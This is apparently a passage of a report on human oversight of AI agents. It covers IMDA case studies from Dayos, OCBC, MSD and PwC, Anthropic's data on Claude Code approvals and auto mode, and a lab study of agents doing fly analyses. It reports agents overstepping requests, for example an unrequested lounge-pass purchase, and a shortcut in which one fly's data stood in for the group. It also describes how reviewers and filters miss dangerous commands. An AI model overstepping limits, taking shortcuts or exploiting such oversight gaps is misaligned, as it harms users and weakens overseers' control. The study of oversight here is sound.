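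Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses such limits for an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and logs the attempt. Suppose salaries come to $500,000 and the director sets the ceiling at $510,000. If a misplaced decimal point turned the total into $5 million, the hardware would block the transfer, whatever the agent's reasoning. The agent could still overpay one employee by $5,000, since the total would stay below the ceiling.

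Some risks are too varied for a fixed rule to cover. Google and three Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helped citizens apply for social assistance. The agent was supposed to leave out personal details the application did not need, but it included them in a significant number of cases. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant, or assumed that it had to pass on everything it received. Nobody can list every irrelevant detail in advance, so the framework suggests giving the agent more specific instructions.

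### Dayos's help desk

Dayos is a Singapore-based company that sells Hero, a platform for automating office work. It used Hero to build an agent that replaced the ServiceNow software at its own IT help desk. The switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The agent reads every support ticket from employees, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

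Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the agent's work at each step. The scores put each type into one of three tiers. A password reset that goes wrong does little harm, and an engineer can redo it. A mistake in the chart of accounts, the list of categories a company uses to record its money, does more harm and is only partly reversible, perhaps because someone has already used the wrong figures in a report. Releasing new software to live systems can do serious damage that is difficult to undo.

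The table applies IMDA's account of the three tiers to 1,000 tickets.

| Tier | Tickets | Examples | What the agent does | Who sees the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the employee is satisfied | The employee who asked; a reviewer, if the ticket is in the sample audited every two weeks |
| 2 | 300 | Chart of accounts updates, failed connections between systems | Checks logs, finds the probable cause and proposes a fix | A qualified engineer, who must approve the fix first |
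| 3 | 100 | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Passes the ticket on | The staff who do the work |

No engineer sees the 600 tickets in Tier 1 before the agent acts. The employee who filed the ticket confirms the solution, but she can judge only whether it solved her problem. If she asks for access to one folder and the agent gives her access to the whole drive, she can open her folder and has no reason to object.

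The reviewer has to catch errors of this kind by auditing a cross-section of Tier 1 tickets every two weeks. For each ticket, the log contains the agent's reasons for its classification and a confidence score. Dayos does not give the sample size, which greatly affects the chance of finding mistakes. Suppose the 1,000 tickets arrive in two weeks and the agent makes 12 mistakes in Tier 1 that employees do not notice. A reviewer who reads 30 of the 600 Tier 1 tickets, chosen at random, has a 46% chance of finding at least one of the 12. Reading 150 would raise the chance to 97%. The reviewer could also find more mistakes without reading more tickets by concentrating on those that changed someone's access or had a low confidence score.

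Dayos argues that the agent can handle Tier 1 alone because every action in it is reversible, so errors do no lasting damage. This is convincing for a status inquiry but less so for an access request. If the agent mistakenly gives an employee access to salary records, an engineer can withdraw it two weeks later, but she will still know any salaries she has read.

For each of the 300 tickets in Tier 2, the engineer receives a summary of the diagnosis and the proposed fix, and nothing happens until she approves the fix. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours, or most of one engineer's time for two weeks. She also needs access to the logs the agent used, because without them she can check whether the fix suits the diagnosis but not whether the diagnosis is right.

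The weakest point is the sorting. Dayos's staff assigned each type of ticket to a tier, but the agent decides which type a particular ticket is. "Access requests" are in Tier 1 and "permission modifications" are in Tier 3, though giving someone access usually means changing a permission. If a contractor asks for access to the payroll folder and the agent treats this as a routine access request, the ticket closes once the contractor confirms that the folder opens. If the agent instead put a routine request in too high a tier, an engineer would lose only a few minutes. Dayos could prevent the dangerous mistake by blocking the agent's own account from changing payroll permissions, so that a wrongly sorted ticket would fail and go to a person. Dayos's description of the system does not mention such a block.

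Dayos has also published a different figure for how much the agent does alone. In the framework, the agent handles all Tier 1 tickets, which make up 60% of the total. In Alvinology's *Dayos Releases Athena* (2026), a product announcement, the company instead claims that the agent resolves 60% of Tier 1 tickets. If both the tier's size and the second figure are right, the agent resolves 360 of the 1,000 tickets alone and people handle the other 240 in Tier 1. The announcement may define "Tier 1" differently, but the discrepancy matters when deciding how many engineers the help desk still needs.

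Dayos plans to reconsider some Tier 3 actions as safeguards improve. A good record on password resets would be weak evidence for that decision, because it reveals little about how the agent would handle a software release.

### OCBC's memos and MSD's five levels

The Singapore bank OCBC gives its agent much less freedom than Dayos does. Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking subsidiary, uses the agent to draft source-of-wealth memos, which explain how a client became rich. The bank needs these memos to avoid taking in criminal money. The agent extracts information from tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then writes a draft and checks it. According to IMDA, it starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it and has no authority to decide anything. People review its work after it assesses the financial documents and again at the end.

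The Straits Times (2025) reported that relationship managers, who look after the clients, review and refine each draft before internal review teams assess it. A central system also monitors the output for hallucinations, which are statements the model has made up. At least two groups of people therefore review every memo, whereas engineers never review most of Dayos's tickets. The bank's additional review makes sense because a bank that has accepted stolen money cannot correct the mistake by closing the account.

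The reviewers' task has changed, though. Bank of Singapore (2025) announced that writing a report now takes one hour instead of 10 days. A relationship manager who wrote the report herself had to go through the client's documents. If she starts from a finished draft, she may not notice that it leaves out, for example, the sale of a house. To catch omissions, she still has to open at least some of the documents, which takes up part of the time the agent saved.

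OCBC's descriptions of the agent also differ. According to *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data*, from OCBC's annual report, the agent "independently initiates and coordinates tasks", while the framework rules out self-initiated actions. Both can be true if a workflow starts the agent and the agent then starts smaller tasks, such as looking for gaps in the data. The annual report adds that the agent continually refines its behaviour using past inputs. This makes oversight harder, because reviewers who have learned what mistakes to expect may later face different ones. IMDA recommends that deployers define which changes require a new review, such as a model update or a drop in performance, but gradual refinement may not trigger one.

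MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts whole agents instead of individual tasks. It assigns each agent to one of five levels of agency, based on factors such as what the agent can do, what data it can access, and how much human oversight it has. Agents at the lower levels go through a short approval process, and those in the middle need an AI impact assessment. Higher levels require a review of how the agent fits into the company's systems, and tests where appropriate. MSD does not consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels. It was still building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and would not enable higher levels of autonomy until that software was in place.

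A company of MSD's size would struggle to score every type of task its employees might give an agent. Sorting by agent takes less work but is less precise. Dayos's agent has a different degree of freedom in each tier, and a single level for the whole agent would either delay password resets or let risky changes through. MSD has a separate rule for one common source of trouble, the agents that many software suppliers now build into their products. By default, it confines each of these agents to its supplier's own product, because the supplier may not have tested how the agent behaves on other systems.

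### The companies' accounts as evidence

These accounts come from the companies themselves, and IMDA presents them as practical examples, not audit results. Dayos also has a commercial interest in its case, which it cites as proof in the announcement that Alvinology published. The companies' figures mostly measure speed and cost (45 days, $121,000 a year, one hour instead of 10 days). In the framework, none of the four companies (Dayos, OCBC, MSD and PwC) reports what share of an agent's actions were wrong or how often reviewers rejected its work. Other companies can copy how these firms divide the work, but they can't tell from the accounts how many mistakes get past the reviewers.

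Outside testers could supply some of the missing figures. In October 2026 Singapore introduced a guide to testing agents, which advises examining what an agent does throughout a task as well as its final output. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported that a new programme had also accredited its first five testing firms, including PwC Singapore. Accreditation lasts a year and covers specific skills, so deployers still have to find a firm that can test for the risks they are worried about.

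### Who answers for what inside a company

IMDA divides duties among four groups. Boards and senior managers set the goals and decide what agents may be used for, what data they may access, and how staff pass problems to someone with more authority. Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it. Security teams set minimum protections, look for weaknesses and respond to incidents. Users have to follow the rules, attend training and report faults.

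If the contractor in the help desk example gets into the payroll folder, senior managers have to explain why they let an agent handle access requests in a company with confidential payroll files. The product team should have tested the agent with ambiguous tickets, and the security team should have blocked it from changing payroll permissions. The contractor should have reported the mistake, but user reports are a poor safeguard against errors that benefit the user, and she may not know there was a mistake, since she got what she asked for.

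PwC Singapore applies a similar division to a three-agent system that drafts research and analysis for internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the system serves a legitimate need and makes sure people oversee it. The technology risk team advises on controls and access. AI Factory, the unit that built the system, maintains it and watches for changes in the underlying models so that users do not have to. Subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

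With this division, a specialist who finds an invented figure can correct the draft. But if the same fault appears in 20 reports, someone has to take the system out of use, and PwC's account does not specify who can do that. The use case owner is the natural choice, since she is accountable for how people use the system. She could do it only if AI Factory gave her the means and the specialists told her about the errors they had corrected. If they fix their drafts without telling her, she will continue to believe that the system works.

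Boards are too far from daily work to catch such errors, but they can require others to look for them. The Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI* recommends that boards and executives approve a written statement of authority for each agent. The statement should cover the decisions the agent may make, its financial limits, the events that require escalation and the matters reserved for people. The institute also wants boards to oversee the sampling of live decisions, and internal auditors to check whether agents stay within their authority. It suggests that directors ask whether human oversight happens in practice or is just a formality. An executive can say in good faith that it happens without having any evidence, so directors should ask for figures on the reviewers as well as on the agent.

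### Checking the reviewers

IMDA's override rate and response times are two such figures. As with the refund agent, a low override rate can reflect either accurate proposals or careless approval. Suppose Dayos's engineer rejects three of the 300 fixes proposed in Tier 2, an override rate of 1%. The records would show the same three rejections whether the agent made three mistakes and she caught them all, or it made 30 and she approved the other 27.

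If *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong and *c* is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches, the override rate is *e* × *c*, provided she never rejects a good proposal. A 1% rate could mean that the agent is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches every error, or that the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches a tenth of its errors. If reviewers sometimes reject good proposals, the rate is even harder to interpret. A manager who demanded a higher rate might only get more needless rejections.

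Response times help a little in showing whether engineers read the proposals they approve. An engineer who approves a complicated fix in eight seconds has probably not read it, but one who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else. Comparing times for easy and difficult tickets is more useful, since someone who reads the proposals should take longer over the difficult ones. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This can expose a careless reviewer, but if most of the team is careless, the reviewer who stands out may be the only one reading the proposals.

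Planting known errors would distinguish between the two explanations for a low override rate. Over the same two weeks, Dayos could mix 20 deliberately wrong fixes in with the 300 real ones. An engineer who reads carefully should reject nearly all 20. If she rejects only two, her catch rate is about 10%, and dividing the 1% override rate on real proposals by that rate suggests that about 10% of the agent's real proposals are wrong. This estimate is rough, because catching two errors out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate of anywhere from about 1% to 32%. But even 32% would be far too low for a reviewer who is the only check on the agent.

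Airports test their staff in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The framework does not mention planted errors, though its advice on the open-source agent OpenClaw includes testing before launch whether human review works as intended. The planted fixes should resemble mistakes the agent has really made, since obvious ones would make the engineer look more careful than she is. The software must also block any that she approves. Dayos should tell its engineers that it runs such tests, but not which tickets are false.

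If the engineer caught only two of the 20, Dayos would have to give her fewer proposals or more time for each. It would also need someone else to recheck the 297 real fixes she had approved, about 27 of which would probably be wrong.

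## Users approving and interrupting a coding agent

The Singapore companies published almost nothing about how carefully their reviewers work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, knows much more about the people who supervise Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software. In early 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings. Users could approve the action, turn on automatic approval for everything, or interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how often they did each and how their habits changed with experience.

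### What Anthropic could observe

One of the study's two sources is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish and see how long the agent ran and when the user stepped in. However, people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming, where they can test the result before anyone relies on it. Users may behave differently when an agent pays refunds or handles medical files.

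The second source is Anthropic's developer interface, through which thousands of customers connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from it, each a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message. The sample covers many more kinds of work than the first source, but Anthropic cannot reliably link one call to the next, so it cannot tell whether a harmless-looking step belonged to a harmful task. It also cannot see whether a customer's staff check the work afterwards. Agents that make many calls are overrepresented. One that makes 300 small edits to a program is 300 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that makes a single payment.

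To protect customers' privacy, the researchers had Claude rate each sampled call for risk, autonomy and human involvement instead of reading the calls themselves. Anthropic checked these ratings against data it could inspect. When Claude found no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper bounds.

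### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

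Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they oversee the agent rather than paying less attention. New users who approve each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

Part of the increase may have occurred because the heaviest users were readier to trust the agent from the start. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

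The median turn was short, at about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each user instruction led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. A user who watches only the general direction of the work can easily miss a dangerous command.

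The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this as a benefit of training the model to pause when a request is ambiguous. But only 11% of the agent's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches.

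*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rarely stopped to ask in almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions were from Claude Code. Both this and Anthropic's finding can be true, because Anthropic compared these stops with interruptions, which are also rare. An agent that is confident but wrong has no reason to ask, so these stops cannot replace a limit in the surrounding software.

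In the sample from the developer interface, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, although some may have been part of tests. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

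### Why frequent interruptions are weak evidence of oversight

Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, so even they let more than 90% run without stepping in, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* pointed out. That may be fine if the other turns were harmless, but the rate does not show whether users stopped the right ones. Someone who interrupts nine turns in 100 because the agent is slow, and lets it delete a backup in another, has the same rate as someone who stops nine serious mistakes.

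Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that they mostly care about getting the job done. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm is not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 57% of whom said they watched the agent and stepped in when needed. Asked why they intervened, 65% mentioned that the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% mentioned that it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

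The interruption rate also leaves out refusals. Suppose that over 100 turns, a new user interrupts five times and refuses 12 requests, while an experienced user interrupts nine times and refuses four requests. The experienced user interrupts more often but stops the agent fewer times overall, 13 compared with 17.

Users often object only after the agent has finished. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent in their next message. A programmer can usually still repair faulty code at that point, but a user cannot take back an email the agent has sent to a customer. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person who is asked only after the agent has done something irreversible has received a notification and has no control.

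If Anthropic's interpretation is right, people who give an agent more freedom should make up for it in other ways, but Wu and colleagues looked for this and did not find it. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy used no more safeguards than others, and they more often approved actions without close review. Careful review of the finished code did not make up for this either. Among developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing code also does not reveal, for instance, that the agent opened a file of passwords. These findings rest on developers' own accounts of their habits, but they count against the idea that experienced users replace approval with equally careful watching.

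### Approval fatigue

Anthropic has better evidence for the other half of its argument, that approving every action protects people less than it seems to. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

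Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports newer figures. Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them, but a high approval rate alone is as ambiguous as a low override rate. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, though people also have more to disagree about in a plan because it involves preferences as well as safety.

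In an experiment described in the same article, a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

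The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. But their sessions lasted only about 11 minutes and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal, whereas in real use sessions are much longer and harmful requests are rare.

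Many people turn off permission requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had ever either done this or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the reports, and in 31 the request showed the command but not its effect on the user's files.

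Some staff can therefore let a coding agent act without approving any of its actions, even when company policy requires them to approve every one. Anthropic can see this across its customers, but an employer needs its own records to see it. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

### An automatic filter in place of the user

Anthropic responded by no longer asking users about most actions. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans started in "auto mode", in which a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. In October the company announced it would extend this default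 to most of its other Claude apps.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. As with other combined checks, the people tended to miss the same commands as the software. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%.

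Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task.

Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that the filter would still let through 11% of dangerous commands, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

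Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells Claude Code, and a law that required approval of every action would slow the product down. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes. The independent surveys support its claims about approval fatigue, but the claim that auto mode is safer depends more on tests that Anthropic designed or commissioned.

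### A reviewer with 200 requests a day

Filtering can also leave the final decision to a person. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. She sees a harmful one about once a week and, because she is in a hurry, catches half of them. Her employer then installs a filter that sends her only 10 requests a day, including 90% of the harmful ones. Now that she has time to read properly, she catches 90% of the harmful requests that reach her. Together, the filter and the reviewer catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all harmful requests.

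The table shows the results over 100 working days, in which the agent makes 20,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. The reviewer is assumed never to refuse a harmless request.

| Arrangement | Requests she reads | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reviews everything in a hurry | 20,000 | 10 (50%) | 10 | 0 |
| The filter selects and she reviews carefully | 1,000 | 16.2 (81%) | 3.8 | 0 |
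| The filter selects but she is no more careful | 1,000 | 9 (45%) | 11 | 0 |
| The filter blocks whatever it selects | 0 | 18 (90%) | 2 | 982 |

Adding the reviewer to the filter lowers the share of harmful actions caught by nine percentage points, but it lets the agent go ahead with 982 harmless actions that the filter alone would have stopped. That is worthwhile if the blocked work matters and the harm is moderate. A company that a single miss could ruin should let the filter block actions without her review.

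The improvement from 50% to 81% also depends on the reviewer using the extra time well. If the filter still finds 90% of the harmful requests, she has to catch more than 56% of those she sees to beat the original 50%. Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people review more carefully when they have fewer requests. A second group had a model that handled the safest actions, which cut the number of requests from 18 to 10. They still saw all seven of the excessive ones but blocked 54% of them, slightly fewer than the people who reviewed everything. A cut from 200 to 10 is much larger, though, and might have more effect.

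*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating reviewers to protect their attention, but rest may not be enough. In Anthropic's experiment, even testers who had seen few requests caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, if a filter found 90% of the harmful requests and passed them to reviewers, the reviewers would catch only about 15% of all harmful requests.

Better information might help more. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the agent's changes were less likely to approve several risky types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. The survey cannot show that the comparisons made developers more careful. Still, a reviewer has more information to judge when a request reads "this will delete 4,200 customer records" than when it shows only the command.

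The employer also has to check the filter. It misses two harmful requests among the 19,000 it does not select, so someone reading those at random would have to read about 9,500 to find one, which would take far too long. Planting known harmful requests, as Dayos could do with its engineers, would test both the filter and the reviewer much faster.

### Should a rule require approval of every action?

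Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules to prescribe how people supervise agents. It says that a requirement to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene.

The evidence on approval fatigue supports the first part of this argument. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the cost of overseeing agents in real time can cancel out the benefit of letting them work alone. But it also notes that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents either, particularly when they take irreversible actions, which is when watching and stepping in is least useful.

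Anthropic's preferred standard is also easy to satisfy nominally, since anyone with a stop button is arguably in a position to intervene, even if they are answering email while the agent works. Claude Code's users have full authority to stop it, so a warning can go straight to someone who can act on it. However, that person also wants the task finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the burden of oversight currently falls almost entirely on such users, and that developers and employers should take on more of it. Employers can already do some of this in Claude Code, where administrators can set the approval mode for the whole organisation.

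*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends requiring approval only at selected points, which would avoid most of the fatigue. If only irreversible actions needed approval, and they made up 0.8% of the total as in Anthropic's sample, a reviewer whose agent takes 200 actions a day would have to approve one or two. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which is close to such a rule.

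Regulators could also require evidence that the review works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes judging oversight by how many problems people detect, how well they intervene, how long it takes and whether they can repair the damage. A deployer that wanted to replace approvals with monitoring would then have to show that its monitors catch at least as many planted errors as its approvers did. The testers' results suggest that a deployer that relied on approvals might struggle to pass the same test.

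## Checking agents' work in a computational biology laboratory

A programmer can usually run a coding agent's program to see whether it works. A scientific analysis is harder to check this way, because a wrong procedure can produce a believable number and often nobody knows the right number in advance. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents could do routine analyses in a way scientists would accept.

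The laboratory's team made test tasks from its ordinary work, such as computing a statistic, drawing a plot or updating a results file. It gave these tasks to several agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and repeated them with different versions and instructions. The team fixed the conditions beforehand and examined the results, logs and failures afterwards, but nobody watched the agents continuously. Passi and Singh's notes come from meetings between October and December 2025, and the scientists' names are pseudonyms.

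### Goal, plan and execution

An agent can misunderstand its user's goal, or it can make a good plan and depart from it when a tool fails or a file differs from what it expected. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did. The gap exists because the user delegates judgement as well as work. A spreadsheet formula averages a column the same way every time, but an agent asked for an average may decide for itself which rows to leave out.

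A correct result can therefore rest on a procedure that no scientist would accept. Passi and Singh distinguish an agent's working, the steps it happened to take, from a method, an agreed way of doing a task that lets others trust, repeat or dispute the result. The difference matters even when the result is right, because the laboratory will use the same agent on new data, where there is no known answer to check against.

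### Auditing afterwards

In one test, the agent had to analyse recordings of fruit flies exposed to a small light that turned on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every video frame, and the agent had to compare the speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory's practice is to average each fly's speeds first and then average across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with values close enough to the correct ones to pass.

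The team reviewed the agent's steps and found that the agent had used a single fly with a lot of tracking data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

An agent needs luck to pass the test this way. Suppose five flies move at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimetres per second, and the test accepts any average between 9 and 11. An agent that picks one fly at random has a one in five chance of passing, because only the third fly's speed is in that range. If the team repeated the test on a second group with a similar spread, the agent would pass both only one time in 25. More test data would expose many such shortcuts without anyone reading a log, but the team would need to know the right answer for each group. Asking the agent to report the variation between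 flies would work even on new data, since five copies of one fly have no variation.

The team found this error by auditing, but only after the agent had finished and only because they checked more than the result. That is early enough in a test, but if the agent had already sent the figures to a journal, the laboratory would have had to correct them publicly.

Audits also take time. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One in which the system's five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

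### Monitoring during the work

Nobody in the laboratory watched the agents live, so Passi and Singh illustrate monitoring with a conversation in which Ryo explained how he checks whether an analysis still makes sense. The task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance (leg on the ground) or swing (leg in the air).

Ryo first plots the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't follow this pattern, something has already gone wrong. The agent then converts position into velocity, smooths out the noise and counts a leg as on the ground when it moves slower than 20 millimetres per second. These labels make sense only while the fly is walking, because a grooming fly also moves its legs, so the agent must match the velocities with a second file that lists the walking periods.

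Ryo can check all this on a few graphs. Passi and Singh conclude that developers should show users the few signs they need to recognise a problem in time, instead of a scrolling record of everything the agent does.

The graphs may still not reveal an error that Ryo described. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame. The program still runs normally and the graphs look plausible. Suppose a step lasts ten frames, with the leg in the air for four of them. After the shift, two labels in every ten are wrong, but the agent still counts four frames in the air per step, so a summary of the results looks right. The laboratory could catch the shift with an artificial recording in which the leg leaves the ground at a known frame.

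### Setting constraints beforehand

Passi and Singh call the third practice steering. Part of it is setting fixed limits, such as which folders the agent may open or how much computing time it may use. Least-privilege rules like these, which protect a payroll system, are little help against a bad method. They would not have prevented the mistake with the single fly, because the agent only read that fly's data, which it was allowed to do.

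The other part is guidance, such as instructions and background information, and the team disagreed about how much to give. A minimal prompt contained only the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for reading the data. Rachel, who supervised the project, asked her colleagues, "What would we call cheating?" She worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. If the prompt supplies the method, an agent can succeed even if it couldn't have chosen a method itself.

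In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt. Ryo had expected that prompt to make the agent explore more and produce more text, but the maximal prompt used more tokens, the units of text that customers pay for, and so cost more.

A laboratory that only wants a correct analysis has no reason to withhold the method from the agent. But if it tested the agent only with maximally detailed prompts, it does not know how well the agent will perform for a colleague who writes a two-sentence prompt. Guidance also covers only the mistakes its writer foresaw, and few scientists would think to tell an agent to use all the flies. Requiring a table with one row per fly would be more reliable, since a simple program could check the table before accepting the average.

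### How far the laboratory's experience extends

The single fly shows that a correct result does not imply an acceptable method. Passi and Singh give no failure rate, so their study doesn't establish how often agents take such shortcuts. They did fieldwork in several places, but all three of their case studies come from this laboratory. Its team was looking for failures and knew the analyses well, so ordinary users would probably catch fewer. The agents date from late 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes of this kind.

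Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) report similar difficulties among the 17 software developers they interviewed in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent work. One likely reason is that they gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly.

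Many reviewers took shortcuts of their own. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. Reviewers who made the second assumption would have accepted the single-fly result. Some also trusted the agent more when they knew less. One, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although both agents can make the same mistake.

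These interviews make it less likely that the problem is limited to fly research, but they are not fully independent evidence. Passi worked on both studies, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Data & Society (2026) lists Passi as a contract researcher at Microsoft.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh propose that users need knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. The table applies each condition to the test with the light.

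| Condition | What the user needs | In the fly test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To understand what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what the task requires | Ryo knows that the laboratory averages each fly first |
| Observation | To see and interpret the steps as well as the result | The record shows which flies' data the agent used |
| Control | To direct the agent's work and restrict its tools, data and actions | The team can require a figure for every fly |
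| Intervention | To pause, redirect or undo the work before errors spread | The team rejects the average and reruns the analysis |

Passi and Singh's list of four conditions differs from the one in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which also includes self-control and suitable intentions. A scientist could meet all of Passi and Singh's conditions and still accept a convenient result because a deadline is near.

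According to Passi and Singh, developers mostly provide means of intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. They argue that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. The case of the single fly supports this, because nothing looked wrong until the team traced the calculation, so Ryo would have had no reason to press a pause button.

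The claim is too strong for faults with obvious symptoms. In the refund example, the alert that payments had tripled was reason enough to suspend the agent before reading the log. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed likewise took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Stopping on suspicion is sensible when an unnecessary pause does little harm. If stopping could leave customer records split between two databases, the operator needs to know more first.

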